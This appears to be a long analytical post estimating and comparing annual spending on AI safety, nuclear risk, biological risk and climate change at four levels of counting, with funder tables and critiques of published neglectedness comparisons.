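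*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a World Bank estimate that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimum standards would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year for five years, and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. The Pandemic Fund's grants are a fraction of that. But countries also pay for their own laboratories and clinics, and nobody has a good worldwide figure for how much of this spending reduces the risk of a pandemic.

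### Private giving

Coefficient Giving is probably the largest private funder that specialises in the worst biological risks. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017 and another $19.5 million in 2019, each to be spent over several years. Sentinel Bio, a newer grantmaker, works only on biosecurity. Grantmakers in this field sometimes fund one another, so the same money can be counted twice.

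There seems to be no public database of biosecurity grants like the one for nuclear grants. A reasonable guess is that specialist funders together give $30–90 million a year. Some of these grants could also count as AI safety spending.

Philanthropy for vaccines could double the total. In January 2022 the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, together pledged $300 million to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which develops vaccines against epidemic diseases. That is $60 million a year over the coalition's five-year plan. The stated purpose is to prepare for epidemics and pandemics, so the pledge meets the definition of level 1. This gives a range of $30–150 million. The lower end includes only specialist biosecurity funders.

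### Natural, deliberate and engineered threats

Donors who worry about human extinction often care most about engineered pathogens, which could be more dangerous than anything that evolves naturally. None of the counts above isolates spending on engineered pathogens. The closest is the academic category for bioterrorism, but much of that money is for defence against anthrax and smallpox, which are natural pathogens. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so it could not cause a pandemic.

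In the 2017 figures, spending on bioterrorism was about 1.3 times spending on pandemic flu and emerging diseases. Together these categories made up less than a quarter of the health security total, and most of the rest went to programmes for several hazards at once. The emphasis may have shifted since. In ASPR's plan for 2025 to 2029, measures that work against many threats and measures against emerging diseases make up about 65% of the estimated need, and pandemic flu is the largest single threat.

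Many of these measures help whatever the origin of an outbreak. Better hospital ventilation, for example, would slow the spread of an engineered virus as well as a natural one. Others help against only one kind of outbreak. Companies can check orders for synthetic DNA to avoid selling someone the genes of a dangerous virus, but this does nothing about a virus that jumps from bats to people. Stockpiled drugs may help less against an engineered pathogen than a natural one, since an attacker could design the pathogen to resist them.

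A donor concerned only with engineered pandemics should therefore weight shared measures by how well they would work against an engineered pathogen, and judge tractability the same way. Counting only programmes with "bioterrorism" in their description would wrongly leave out ventilation and include anthrax vaccine. Counting the whole $12.1 billion would be just as wrong, because not all of it addresses engineered pandemics.

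Some biological research may raise the risk, for example when scientists make a virus more transmissible to study it, because the virus could escape. Supporters say this research helps to predict and prevent pandemics. Its cost belongs in the separate record, but no reliable total exists for it or for any secret weapons programmes.

### Biological risk at the four levels

At level 2, the low estimate of American spending is about $3 billion. Adding the bioterrorism, flu and emerging disease categories for 2017 gives roughly that amount, as does adding ASPR's development programmes and stockpile for 2026. The high estimate is the $6.7 billion for all countermeasures in 2025, which includes some research with wider aims. The Pandemic Fund and the European authority add about $1.5 billion.

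Level 3 starts from OMB's $12.1 billion and adds the same $1.5 billion, plus the guess of $0.5 billion for the World Health Organization. The sum is probably too low as a world total because it leaves out most national budgets.

Level 4 has no natural limit, because hospitals, sanitation and routine vaccination all reduce the damage from a pandemic. The world spent nearly $10 trillion on health in 2021, so without a cut-off for relevance, spending on biological risk would appear far higher than the $1.9–2.5 trillion spent on climate change.

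| Level | Annual spending | Year | Main sources | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: dedicated philanthropy | $30–150 million | 2022–2026 | Announced grants and pledges, with a guess for specialist funders | Very low |
| Level 2: dedicated spending | $3–7 billion in the United States; about $4.5–8 billion with the Pandemic Fund and the European Union | 2017–2026 | Watson and Watson; ASPR | Low, because main purpose is often unclear |
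| Level 3: apportioned spending | $12 billion in the United States; about $14 billion with international bodies | 2022 for the United States, 2022–2027 for the rest | Office of Management and Budget | Medium for the United States, low for the world |
| Level 4: all relevant spending | Tens of billions of dollars at least; nearly $10 trillion if all health care counts | No single year | No direct source | Very low |
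| Separate record: research and weapons work that may raise the risk | Unknown | No single year | No direct source | None |

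## Counting spending on AI safety

Private donors leave the clearest record of spending on AI safety. Governments spend less than donors do. AI companies may spend more than donors and governments combined, but they publish almost nothing an analyst can use. The largest private funders plan to give about five times as much in 2026 as they gave in 2024.

### Private grants in 2025

The most complete list of private funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that makes its grants in public. As of 1 November 2026, its figures, many of which are best guesses, added up to $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

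| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own statements |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate from $130 million of grants that were nearly final in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 | A plan to give "up to" that much across all its causes |
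| Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden | No figure | 100 | More than $60 million raised by August, and a target for the rest |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations published in September |
| Lightcone Commons, a joint fund for several donors | 0 | 45 | The expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
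| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | A mixture of records and estimates |

Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million, or 72%, of the 2025 total, so an error in its figure would matter most. That figure combines $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The figure for the general fund dropped by $12 million over two weeks in September 2026, probably because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants.

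The funder's own count is lower. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2025 commitments to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" at $351 million. Fieldbuilding means training people and building up organisations. This count may leave out grants for policy work, so neither figure is clearly better.

Two smaller corrections are easier. The first is to exclude grants to other causes from the total for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was funded solely by the investor Jaan Tallinn until 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the fund's 89 grantees by the work described on their websites and estimated that $28–31 million of its $34 million went to AI. The second is to avoid double counting the $1.75 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund's platform, which appears in both funders' totals.

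With these corrections, the 2025 total is about $560 million, or $500 million using Coefficient Giving's own count. These totals leave out some giving. Astralis distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, lists $7 million of grants for that year. A reasonable range for level 1 in 2025 is $500–600 million.

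Some estimates are much lower because they use a narrower definition of AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from $220 million for "strict" AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving's commitments alone were larger than that, so the strict definition must exclude much of what the biggest funder calls AI safety. That definition might suit someone interested only in technical research, but spending on the other three risks would then need to be defined just as strictly.

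Recipients' funding announcements are a poor way to fill gaps in the list. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments made to the research organisation in 2025. Its backers included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants are already in the total, so adding the commitments could count some of the money twice. The amount FAR.AI spent in 2025 may also differ from the amount committed that year.

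### Grants and plans in 2026

Much of the $1.85 billion for 2026 is money funders hope to give. By early November, Coefficient Giving's public lists contained $287 million of AI and general catastrophic-risk grants for the year. The lists omitted three large grants: $160 million to Resolution (a new alignment research organisation), more than $70 million to the research lab Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Adding these gives $527 million.

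The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $63 million, of which perhaps $54 million is for AI if the split is the same as in 2025. Manifund's donors gave about $7 million. These amounts bring the total traceable to a published list or a named grant to roughly $600 million.

The true figure is almost certainly higher. Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million in August and expects to pass $1 billion for the year. But some of that money will pay for work in later years. The Redwood grant covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. If both organisations spend evenly, about $58 million of the two grants' combined $138 million pays for a single year's work.

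The larger plans could also be delayed. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A commenter disagreed, naming five organisations that could each use an extra $10 million. Both may be right, since a funder can have too few staff to investigate groups that are ready to grow. Either way, money still in a donor's account has not yet paid for any safety work.

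The post also mentions dozens of other funders whom Coefficient Giving advises. If one of them reports a grant and Coefficient Giving includes it in the money it "moved", the grant is counted twice in the field's total. BlueDot Impact, which trains people and makes small grants, is a clearer case of double counting. Manifund projects about $11 million for all of 2026, based on BlueDot's grants up to November. Coefficient Giving finances much of BlueDot's work and in 2025 awarded it $25.6 million over three years.

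Removing BlueDot's grants, the other known transfers and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's non-AI work lowers planned spending for 2026 by about $25 million. A larger correction for the OpenAI Foundation's grants, explained below, brings the total to about $1.7 billion. Level 1 for 2026 is therefore between $0.6 billion, counting only traceable grants, and $1.7 billion, if funders carry out their plans.

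### Why estimates from 2024 are out of date

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million across all its causes, Longview directed at most about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million. Together, these amounts total roughly $245 million. The same funders, with the Long-Term Future Fund replaced by its successor, plan about $1.27 billion in funding for 2026. That increase alone lowers AI safety's score on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale by about 1.4 points.

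Older figures are further off. The forum answer put one donor's all-time AI grants at $140 million, less than half of what that donor committed in August 2026. Even careful estimates for the same year can conflict. Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy, which implies that donors gave AI safety $450–750 million in 2024, far more than the $245 million above. Its estimate may use a wider definition or include donors whose grants are hard to trace.

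Databases of past grants help with running totals but do not solve this problem. In August 2026, *Announcing Trace* introduced a database containing $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, and by 1 November it contained $3.5 billion. Most of that $700 million increase probably came from better records and estimates rather than new funding. Manifund, which runs Trace, warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses.

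Future totals are even less certain. In PierreChuzeville's base case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders turn shares into grants. In the same model, the field can make good use of only $0.92 billion in 2028. The scenario depends on assumptions about share prices and donors' choices, and it would be a mistake to count either 2028 figure as current spending.

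### Grants for both AI and biosecurity

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has headline figures much larger than its AI safety giving. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a commitment of at least $1 billion over a year, but this also covers medical research, jobs and other programmes. In December 2025 the foundation granted $40.5 million to 208 American community groups. These grants had nothing to do with preventing an AI catastrophe, so the table of funders lists the foundation at zero for 2025.

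The relevant part is the AI resilience programme, led by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants under the programme. The grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, and the foundation has not published how much goes to each.

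Suppose, purely for illustration, that each area receives a quarter.

| Area | Amount | Where it counts at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety | $32.5 million | AI safety |
| Cybersecurity | $32.5 million | AI safety, if the main aim is to stop catastrophic attacks that use AI |
| Biosecurity | $32.5 million | Biological risk |
| Young people | $32.5 million | Neither |

AI safety then gets $65 million and biological risk gets $32.5 million. An analyst who went only by the programme's name would enter $130 million under AI safety. If a colleague noticed the biosecurity grants and also entered the full amount under biological risk, $130 million of giving would be counted as $260 million. The mistake would matter more for biological risk than for AI, since $130 million is near the top of the earlier level 1 range for biological risk.

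The foundation's biosecurity spending belongs under biological risk at levels 1 and 2, because Zaremba gives priority to measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These would help just as much in a natural pandemic. An analyst could give AI safety a share at level 3, because the foundation's concern is that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create. The correction used above is $125 million, half of the $250 million expected from the foundation in 2026.

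The British government's new AI biosecurity initiative poses the same problem. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists it under "AI Security", with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. AI is mainly a tool for finding outbreaks here, so the £165 million is biological risk spending. A $3.4 million Hewlett Foundation grant pays researchers to find out whether AI models' test scores reflect what the models can do in a real biology laboratory (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*). Neither AI risk nor biological risk is clearly the main subject, so half the grant, $1.7 million, should count toward each.

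Coefficient Giving reports biosecurity separately, which makes counting easier. It gave $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The earlier range of $30–150 million for biological philanthropy is therefore still plausible for 2025 but too low for 2026.

An investment can also be counted twice. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving and its main donor invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default pass the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Adding the investment to AI safety spending and the shares, whose value is uncertain, to malaria spending would count one payment under two causes.

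### Government programmes

US government funding for the country's main AI safety body has hardly changed, while private giving has risen sharply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models and develops standards. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reports that it received the same amount in each of the two previous years.

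A bill before Congress would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money. An analyst should therefore use $10 million, even though readers will probably see the other two figures more often.

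CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts NIST's AI research and measurement at $55 million, including CAISI's $10 million. The other $45 million covers work with wider aims and belongs at level 3. A separate American programme, AI Forge, pays universities for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, with awards of about $1.5 million each. Ten to twenty awards a year would cost $15–30 million, but that number of awards is an assumption.

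In October 2026, the British government promised its AI Security Institute an additional £120 million, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. The announcement gives a lump sum rather than an annual budget. If the institute spends the money in one year, it adds $161 million to that year's existing funding. If the institute spreads it evenly over four years, it adds about $40 million a year.

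The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities contribute to it, so adding together the institute's budget, the donors' grants and the full fund would count some of the money twice.

The EU AI Office enforces European rules for general-purpose AI models but also promotes the technology, so only part of its budget would count at level 2. We have no usable figure for that part, so we assume $10–50 million for the office and the smaller national institutes together. Adding CAISI, AI Forge and the British increase brings government spending in 2026 to about $75–250 million. This total excludes China's spending and the British institute's existing budget.

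### Company safety teams

The companies that build advanced AI do not publish safety budgets that an analyst could count. Zaremba writes that they are investing "substantial resources" in model safety, but gives no amount. The support that companies do announce is mostly for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a research fund of more than $10 million in 2023, and the data company Mercor promised $5 million for outside research in 2026.

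Larger offers often come as products instead of money. Nvidia promised British researchers computing it valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million of credit to use their models. In each case the company sets the price, and it may spend far less to provide another hour of computing than it charges customers. Such offers belong in the count, but their stated value is nearer to full cost than to incremental cost.

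We have to estimate what the companies spend on their own safety teams. The calculation below covers people at leading AI companies whose main job is to prevent catastrophic harm, and the computing they use. All its inputs are assumptions.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at all leading companies | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Annual cost per person, including shares and overheads | $0.6 million | $0.9 million | $1.2 million |
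| Cost of computing, compared with staff costs | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Total | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.6 billion |

The middle estimate is 800 people at $0.9 million each, or $720 million, plus another 50% for computing. As a check on the cost per person, the small organisation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund offers engineers $250,000–350,000. AI companies compete for scarcer specialists and often pay them partly in shares, and employers also pay for offices, managers and taxes. The computing assumption is harder to defend because a few large experiments could cost more than a team's salaries.

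Job titles would not be enough to count the staff who work on AI safety. Many engineers spend some of their time on work that clearly counts, such as testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon, and some on work that does not, such as stopping a chatbot from giving poor customer service. Including everyone in a department called "trust and safety" could push the total well above the high estimate.

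Adding private grants, government programmes and the company estimate gives $1.0–5.6 billion at level 2 for 2026. The 2025 total is roughly $0.9–4.5 billion, allowing $50–250 million for governments and using the same company estimate because we have no better one for that year. Most of the width of these ranges comes from the estimate for company teams, so a donor who wants to know whether AI safety is neglected would learn more from one company's accurate budget than from further refining the grant lists.

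### Safety work that companies would do anyway

AI companies spend far more on making their products work than on preventing catastrophe, and some of that product spending probably makes AI safer. The rule for commercial investment in clean energy also applies here, so this spending counts in full at level 4, in part at level 3 and not at all at levels 1 and 2. The rule is harder to apply to AI because a training method's effect on the chance of disaster is much harder to measure than a solar panel's effect on emissions.

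Spending on training models to follow instructions is the hardest to classify. A model that ignores its users is dangerous, and some of the training methods grew out of safety research. But an obedient model will also obey someone with bad intentions. No company could sell a chatbot without this training, and by making AI more profitable, it attracts more money to AI development. Someone who thinks the training reduces the risk overall should include its full cost at level 4 and a modest share at level 3, while someone who thinks it raises the risk should put it in the separate record.

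Spending on reliability is more like buying an electric car for its low running costs. Customers pay for software that makes fewer mistakes, which is mostly good for safety, but most of the benefit is protection from everyday failures. Stopping an assistant from inventing restaurant opening times, for example, does very little to prevent a catastrophe. Only work on failures that could become severe should therefore count at level 3.

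Content moderation needs a similar cut-off. Much of it removes harassment, fraud or sexual material, which matters for reasons other than catastrophic risk, but filters that block help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks reduce that risk. If 2% of a hypothetical $500 million moderation budget pays for those filters, $10 million belongs at level 3.

Incremental cost works best as a measure of security spending. Any company would protect its models from ordinary thieves because the models are valuable trade secrets. Protection against a hostile government's hackers costs more, and that extra cost is a fair measure of what the company spends to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. If a company would pay $100 million for ordinary security but pays $160 million to guard against these hackers too, it adds $60 million at level 3 and $160 million at level 4.

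Security products for other organisations are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion of subsidised cybersecurity products, training and support for essential services. The programme could prevent some serious attacks, but it also brings OpenAI new users and protects hospitals from ordinary criminals. The full $1 billion can count at level 4. At level 3, an analyst would count only the part of OpenAI's own cost that relates to catastrophic risk. If that cost were 40% of the advertised value, and a tenth of it related to catastrophic risk, the analyst would count $40 million.

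### Academic research, and all of Alphabet

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that academics with other aims may contribute as much to AI safety as the people who work on it deliberately. We can express its model's results in dollars if we assume that an academic researcher costs $200,000 a year, including equipment.

With the invented values used earlier, 13% of 90,000 AI academics do work with some short-term safety benefit. The level 4 figure is their full cost, about $2.3 billion. The level 3 figure is about $470 million if a fifth of that work also helps with long-term safety, but only $47 million if a fiftieth does.

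The post's 80% discount for effectiveness should not reduce the spending figure, because the university still pays the whole salary. The discount belongs under tractability, as does the quality discount that 80,000 Hours applied to nuclear spending.

Even the upper estimate of academia's indirect contribution to AI safety is smaller than private giving in 2025. The argument that this contribution makes AI safety less neglected was much stronger in 2020, when deliberate spending was a small fraction of what it is today. Every risk also receives indirect help (hospitals help in pandemics, for example), so such help makes AI safety less neglected relative to another problem only if AI safety receives proportionally more of it.

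Counting commercial work requires a limit, or all of Alphabet's operating costs could be called safety spending. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose safety researchers depend on the parent company's revenue, and Alphabet's products all need to work reliably. But helping to fund a company that does some safety work is not enough to put a cost at level 4. A solar panel cuts emissions whatever its owner's motive, whereas selling advertisements or running YouTube does nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe. Alphabet's spending on more capable AI belongs in the separate record, since it may well raise the risk.

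A rough calculation shows how much commercial work could add. Suppose leading companies spend $50–100 billion a year on developing models. If 10–30% of that goes to instruction training, reliability, moderation and security, this work adds $5–30 billion at level 4. If 1–5% goes to work that bears on catastrophic risk, that adds $0.5–5 billion at level 3. As with clean energy, an analyst who counts this work as a resource should not also use it to lower the estimate of the danger.

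| Level | Annual spending | Year | Main sources | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: dedicated philanthropy | $500–600 million | 2025 | Manifund; Coefficient Giving | Medium |
| Level 1: dedicated philanthropy | $0.6 billion traceable; $1.7 billion if funders carry out their plans | 2026 | Manifund; Coefficient Giving | Low, because much of the money is still a plan |
| Level 2: dedicated spending | $0.9–4.5 billion in 2025; $1.0–5.6 billion in 2026 | 2025–2026 | Level 1 sources; Roll Call; HM Treasury; assumed company staff and costs | Low, because companies do not publish safety budgets |
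| Level 3: apportioned spending | $1.5–11 billion | 2026 | Level 2 sources, with assumed shares of company and academic work | Very low |
| Level 4: all relevant spending | $8–39 billion | 2026 | Level 2 sources, OpenAI, and assumed costs of company and academic work | Very low |
| Separate record: development of more capable AI | $50–100 billion, excluding most data centre construction | 2026 | Assumption only | Very low |

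## How the ranking changes when all four are counted the same way

Most published comparisons of the four risks mix levels, years or payers, even when one organisation supplies all the figures. Counting all four the same way still gives no single ranking. Nuclear risk is the most neglected by private giving, and AI safety is the third most neglected. Including government money probably makes AI safety the most neglected, but that depends on a guess about what AI companies spend.

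### What the published comparisons compare

80,000 Hours used to score problems out of 12 for neglectedness. Robert Wiblin's profile of AI for the organization, with figures for 2017, gave AI an 8 for about $10 million of annual funding. A profile from April 2016 gave climate change a 2. According to the reasoning quoted in Martin Hare Robertson's *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019), the world was probably spending $100–1,000 billion a year on climate change, but 80,000 Hours lowered this to an "effective" $10–100 billion because much of the spending would have happened for other reasons, did not focus on extreme warming or was poorly allocated.

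80,000 Hours' current profiles give newer figures. The nuclear risk profile uses $30 million for private giving and 80,000 Hours' quality-adjusted figure of $1 billion for government spending. It also mentions at least $50 million of private giving for AI, a figure that seems to date from about 2020. *Climate change* puts climate spending at over $640 billion a year.

Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* gives both private and total spending for climate change and pandemics, but measures work on AI by the number of people doing it. The forum post *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* compares only private giving.

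| Source | Figure | Level | Year | Payers | Quality discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | AI: $10 million | 2 | 2017 | Not stated | None stated |
| *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*, quoting 80,000 Hours | Climate: $10–100 billion | 4 | 2016 | Everyone | Tenfold |
| 80,000 Hours | AI: at least $50 million | 1 | About 2020 | Private donors | None stated |
| 80,000 Hours | Nuclear: $30 million | 1 | After MacArthur's exit | Private donors | None |
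| 80,000 Hours | Nuclear: $1 billion | 2 or 3 | About 2024 | Governments | Tenfold |
| 80,000 Hours | Pandemics: about $1 billion | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, size not stated |
| 80,000 Hours | Climate: over $640 billion | 4 | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| Todd | Climate: $6–10 billion | 1 | 2024 | Private donors | None stated |
| Todd | Climate: about $1.6 trillion | 4 | 2024 | Everyone | None stated |
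| Todd | Pandemics: $1 billion | 1, loosely defined | Not stated | Private donors | None stated |
| Todd | Pandemics: under $10 billion | 2 or 3 | Not stated | Everyone | None stated |
| Todd | AI: about 1,000 people | Not in dollars | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* | Nuclear: $30 million | 1 | After MacArthur's exit | Private donors | None |
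| *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* | AI and biological risk: hundreds of millions of dollars | 1 | Not stated | Private donors | None |

Only the last pair of figures clearly matches. According to the post, nuclear security is more neglected than AI safety or biosecurity "at least on this dimension", though a full account would include money from every source.

The two early scores aren't directly comparable, because 80,000 Hours discounted the climate figure and apparently not the AI figure. It also published the climate figure before it changed which resources count towards neglectedness, as announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. The discount worked against AI. The six-point gap between the scores represents a thousandfold difference, whereas the undiscounted figures differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Scores like these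 strongly affected the overall ranking. In 2016 80,000 Hours concluded that AI was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated problem on its list, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*.

The mismatch in the current profiles matters more, because it affects which risk ranks first. 80,000 Hours judges nuclear risk "probably less neglected" than AI, although its own figures show less private giving for nuclear risk ($30 million) than for AI (at least $50 million). The judgement makes sense only if the nuclear total includes government money, in which case the AI total should include government and company money too. The AI figure is also badly out of date, since private giving in 2025 was about eleven times as large.

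Todd's climate and pandemic figures are fairly comparable with each other. Climate change receives 6–10 times as much private money as pandemics and more than 160 times as much in total. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a version of the same chapter, says only that climate change gets "over 10 times more investment" than engineered pandemics, so a reader cannot tell whether the gap is closer to 10 times or 160 times.

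Todd also calls pandemics far more neglected than nuclear war, but gives no figure for nuclear war. The nuclear profile puts quality-adjusted spending on the two at about the same level, and private donors give less to nuclear risk than to pandemics.

Counting only staff would make AI safety look five or six times more neglected than counting its funding would. On the scoring scale, a problem gets 6 points for neglectedness if it has 1,000 full-time staff, but about 4.5 if it has $560 million of private giving. 80,000 Hours says to use the lower score, because it reflects where most of the resources are.

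Hare Robertson objects to scoring climate change by its spending. He argues that the problem needs so much capital that even a very large total may be far too little, and that a field with many workers may still have good uses for more. He proposes a neglectedness score of 4 instead of 2. He also raises the tractability score from 4 to 6, where a score of 6 means that doubling resources would solve 10% of the problem. He bases this on a rough calculation that doubling climate investment from $463 billion a year might pay for most of the emission cuts needed by 2050.

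The point about capital is good, but it belongs under tractability, where he had already used it. A neglectedness score of 4 corresponds to $1 billion a year. If the doubling applies to $463 billion, the matching score is about −1.3, and his total for climate change falls from 24 to under 19. The consistency rule is meant to prevent this mistake, which makes an extra dollar look more than 400 times as effective as his own assumptions imply.

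### The opening example, corrected

The forum answer at the start compared one donor's all-time AI grants of $140 million with about $500 billion a year of climate finance. It said the second figure was around 10,000 times the first, but the ratio is about 3,600.

The comparison exaggerates the gap by counting one donor's grants for AI but everyone's money for climate change, and shrinks it by using a running total for AI but a single year for climate change. If the donor had spread the $140 million over five years, for example, the yearly ratio would have been about 18,000.

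With current figures, all climate finance in 2024 ($2,008 billion) is again about 3,600 times AI safety philanthropy in 2025 (roughly $560 million). The ratio is unchanged by coincidence, because both numbers are about four times the old ones. This version uses a single year for each and includes all the known AI donors, but it still compares level 4 with level 1.

Climate philanthropy was $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024, or 21–33 times AI safety philanthropy in 2025. Comparing spending at different levels therefore exaggerates the gap by a factor of about 110 to 170. On 80,000 Hours' scale, that is a little over 4 points, which is enough on its own to rank one problem above another with confidence.

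Even the corrected ratio dates quickly. The table below keeps climate philanthropy at its 2024 level.

| AI safety philanthropy | Climate philanthropy as a multiple of it |
|---|---|
| 2024: about $245 million | 48–75 |
| 2025: about $560 million | 21–33 |
| 2026, traceable grants only: $0.6 billion | 20–31 |
| 2026, if funders carry out their plans: $1.7 billion | 7–11 |

When both are counted at level 4, which includes everything, climate change receives roughly 50–300 times as much as AI safety. This gap is much larger than the philanthropic one but still far below 3,600 times.

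### Four risks at four levels

The table combines the preceding counts. Climate figures cover mitigation only, and a dash means that no usable total exists.

| Level | AI safety | Nuclear risk | Biological risk | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: dedicated philanthropy | $500–600 million (2025); $0.6–1.7 billion (2026) | $20–50 million (2021–2025) | $30–150 million (2022–2026) | $11.7–18.4 billion (2024) |
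| Level 2: dedicated spending | $0.9–4.5 billion (2025); $1.0–5.6 billion (2026) | $2.6–3.9 billion, mostly American; perhaps $5–6 billion worldwide (about 2024) | $4.5–8 billion, mostly American (2017–2026) | $49–56 billion (2024) |
| Level 3: apportioned spending | $1.5–11 billion (2026) | $4–16 billion (2024–2025) | About $14 billion, mostly American (2022–2027) | $0.8–1.2 trillion (2024) |
| Level 4: all relevant spending | $8–39 billion (2026) | — | — | $1.9–2.5 trillion (2024) |

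The comparison is not quite like for like, because the totals come from different years and the nuclear and biological ones leave out most spending by countries other than the United States. Including that spending would make those two risks look less neglected. Inflation between the years is too small to matter when the ranges are this wide.

| Level | From most to least neglected | How firm the order is |
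|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Nuclear, biological, AI, climate | Firm, except for biological risk |
| Level 2 | AI, then nuclear and biological about equal, then climate | Only climate's place is firm |
| Level 3 | AI or nuclear, then biological, then climate | Only climate's place is firm |
| Level 4 | AI ahead of climate; the other two have no place | Firm for that pair |

At level 1, AI safety received about 18 times as much as nuclear risk in 2025, assuming nuclear giving was $32 million a year, the amount left after MacArthur's exit. Nuclear risk is therefore more neglected. The ratio could be from 10 to 30, but AI safety received more under every combination of the estimates.

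The ranges for nuclear and biological philanthropy overlap. Nuclear risk still ranks first for 2025, as the least funded, because Coefficient Giving alone gave biosecurity $65 million that year, more than the top of the nuclear range.

Biological risk is harder to rank against AI safety. If Todd's figure of $1 billion for pandemic philanthropy is right, biological risk received more private money than AI safety in 2025, and AI safety becomes the second most neglected risk at level 1. Coefficient Giving's grants and the Gates and Wellcome vaccine pledge come to only about $125 million a year, so most of the $1 billion would have to come from broader giving to vaccines and global health. By the stricter definition used for the other three risks, biological risk is still more neglected than AI safety. But nobody publishes a list of biosecurity grants that could confirm either ranking.

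### Government money moves AI up the list

Going from level 1 to level 2 multiplies the nuclear total by at least 80 and the AI total by about three, using the middle estimate for AI company teams. The nuclear total grows more because governments fund most of the spending on nuclear risk but very little of the spending on AI safety. They will spend perhaps $75–250 million on AI safety in 2026, compared with at least $2.6 billion a year on nuclear risk and several billion on biological risk.

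Most of the nuclear total comes from one American budget, the $2.5 billion for non-proliferation, counterterrorism and emergency response. Without it, nuclear spending at level 2 would be between $0.1 billion and $1.4 billion, and nuclear risk would probably be the most neglected at this level as well. Someone who cares only about war between countries that already have nuclear weapons has a reason to leave out most of this budget, but should then also narrow the other three risks to their worst cases, which would shrink their totals.

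AI safety's place in the ranking depends on how much companies spend on their own safety teams. Private donors and governments together spent about $0.7 billion in 2025. Adding the middle estimate of $1.1 billion for companies gives $1.8 billion, which is below the lowest nuclear figure. AI safety would match that figure if companies spent $1.9 billion. They could reach that with the 800 staff in the middle estimate if each cost $1.2 million a year and computing cost as much as the staff did in total.

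For AI safety spending to match the worldwide guess for nuclear risk, companies would have to spend about $4.4 billion, but the high estimate of their spending is $3.6 billion. So AI safety was probably the most neglected of the four at level 2 in 2025. This conclusion depends on an assumed number of employees for AI safety and a guess about Russia and China for nuclear risk.

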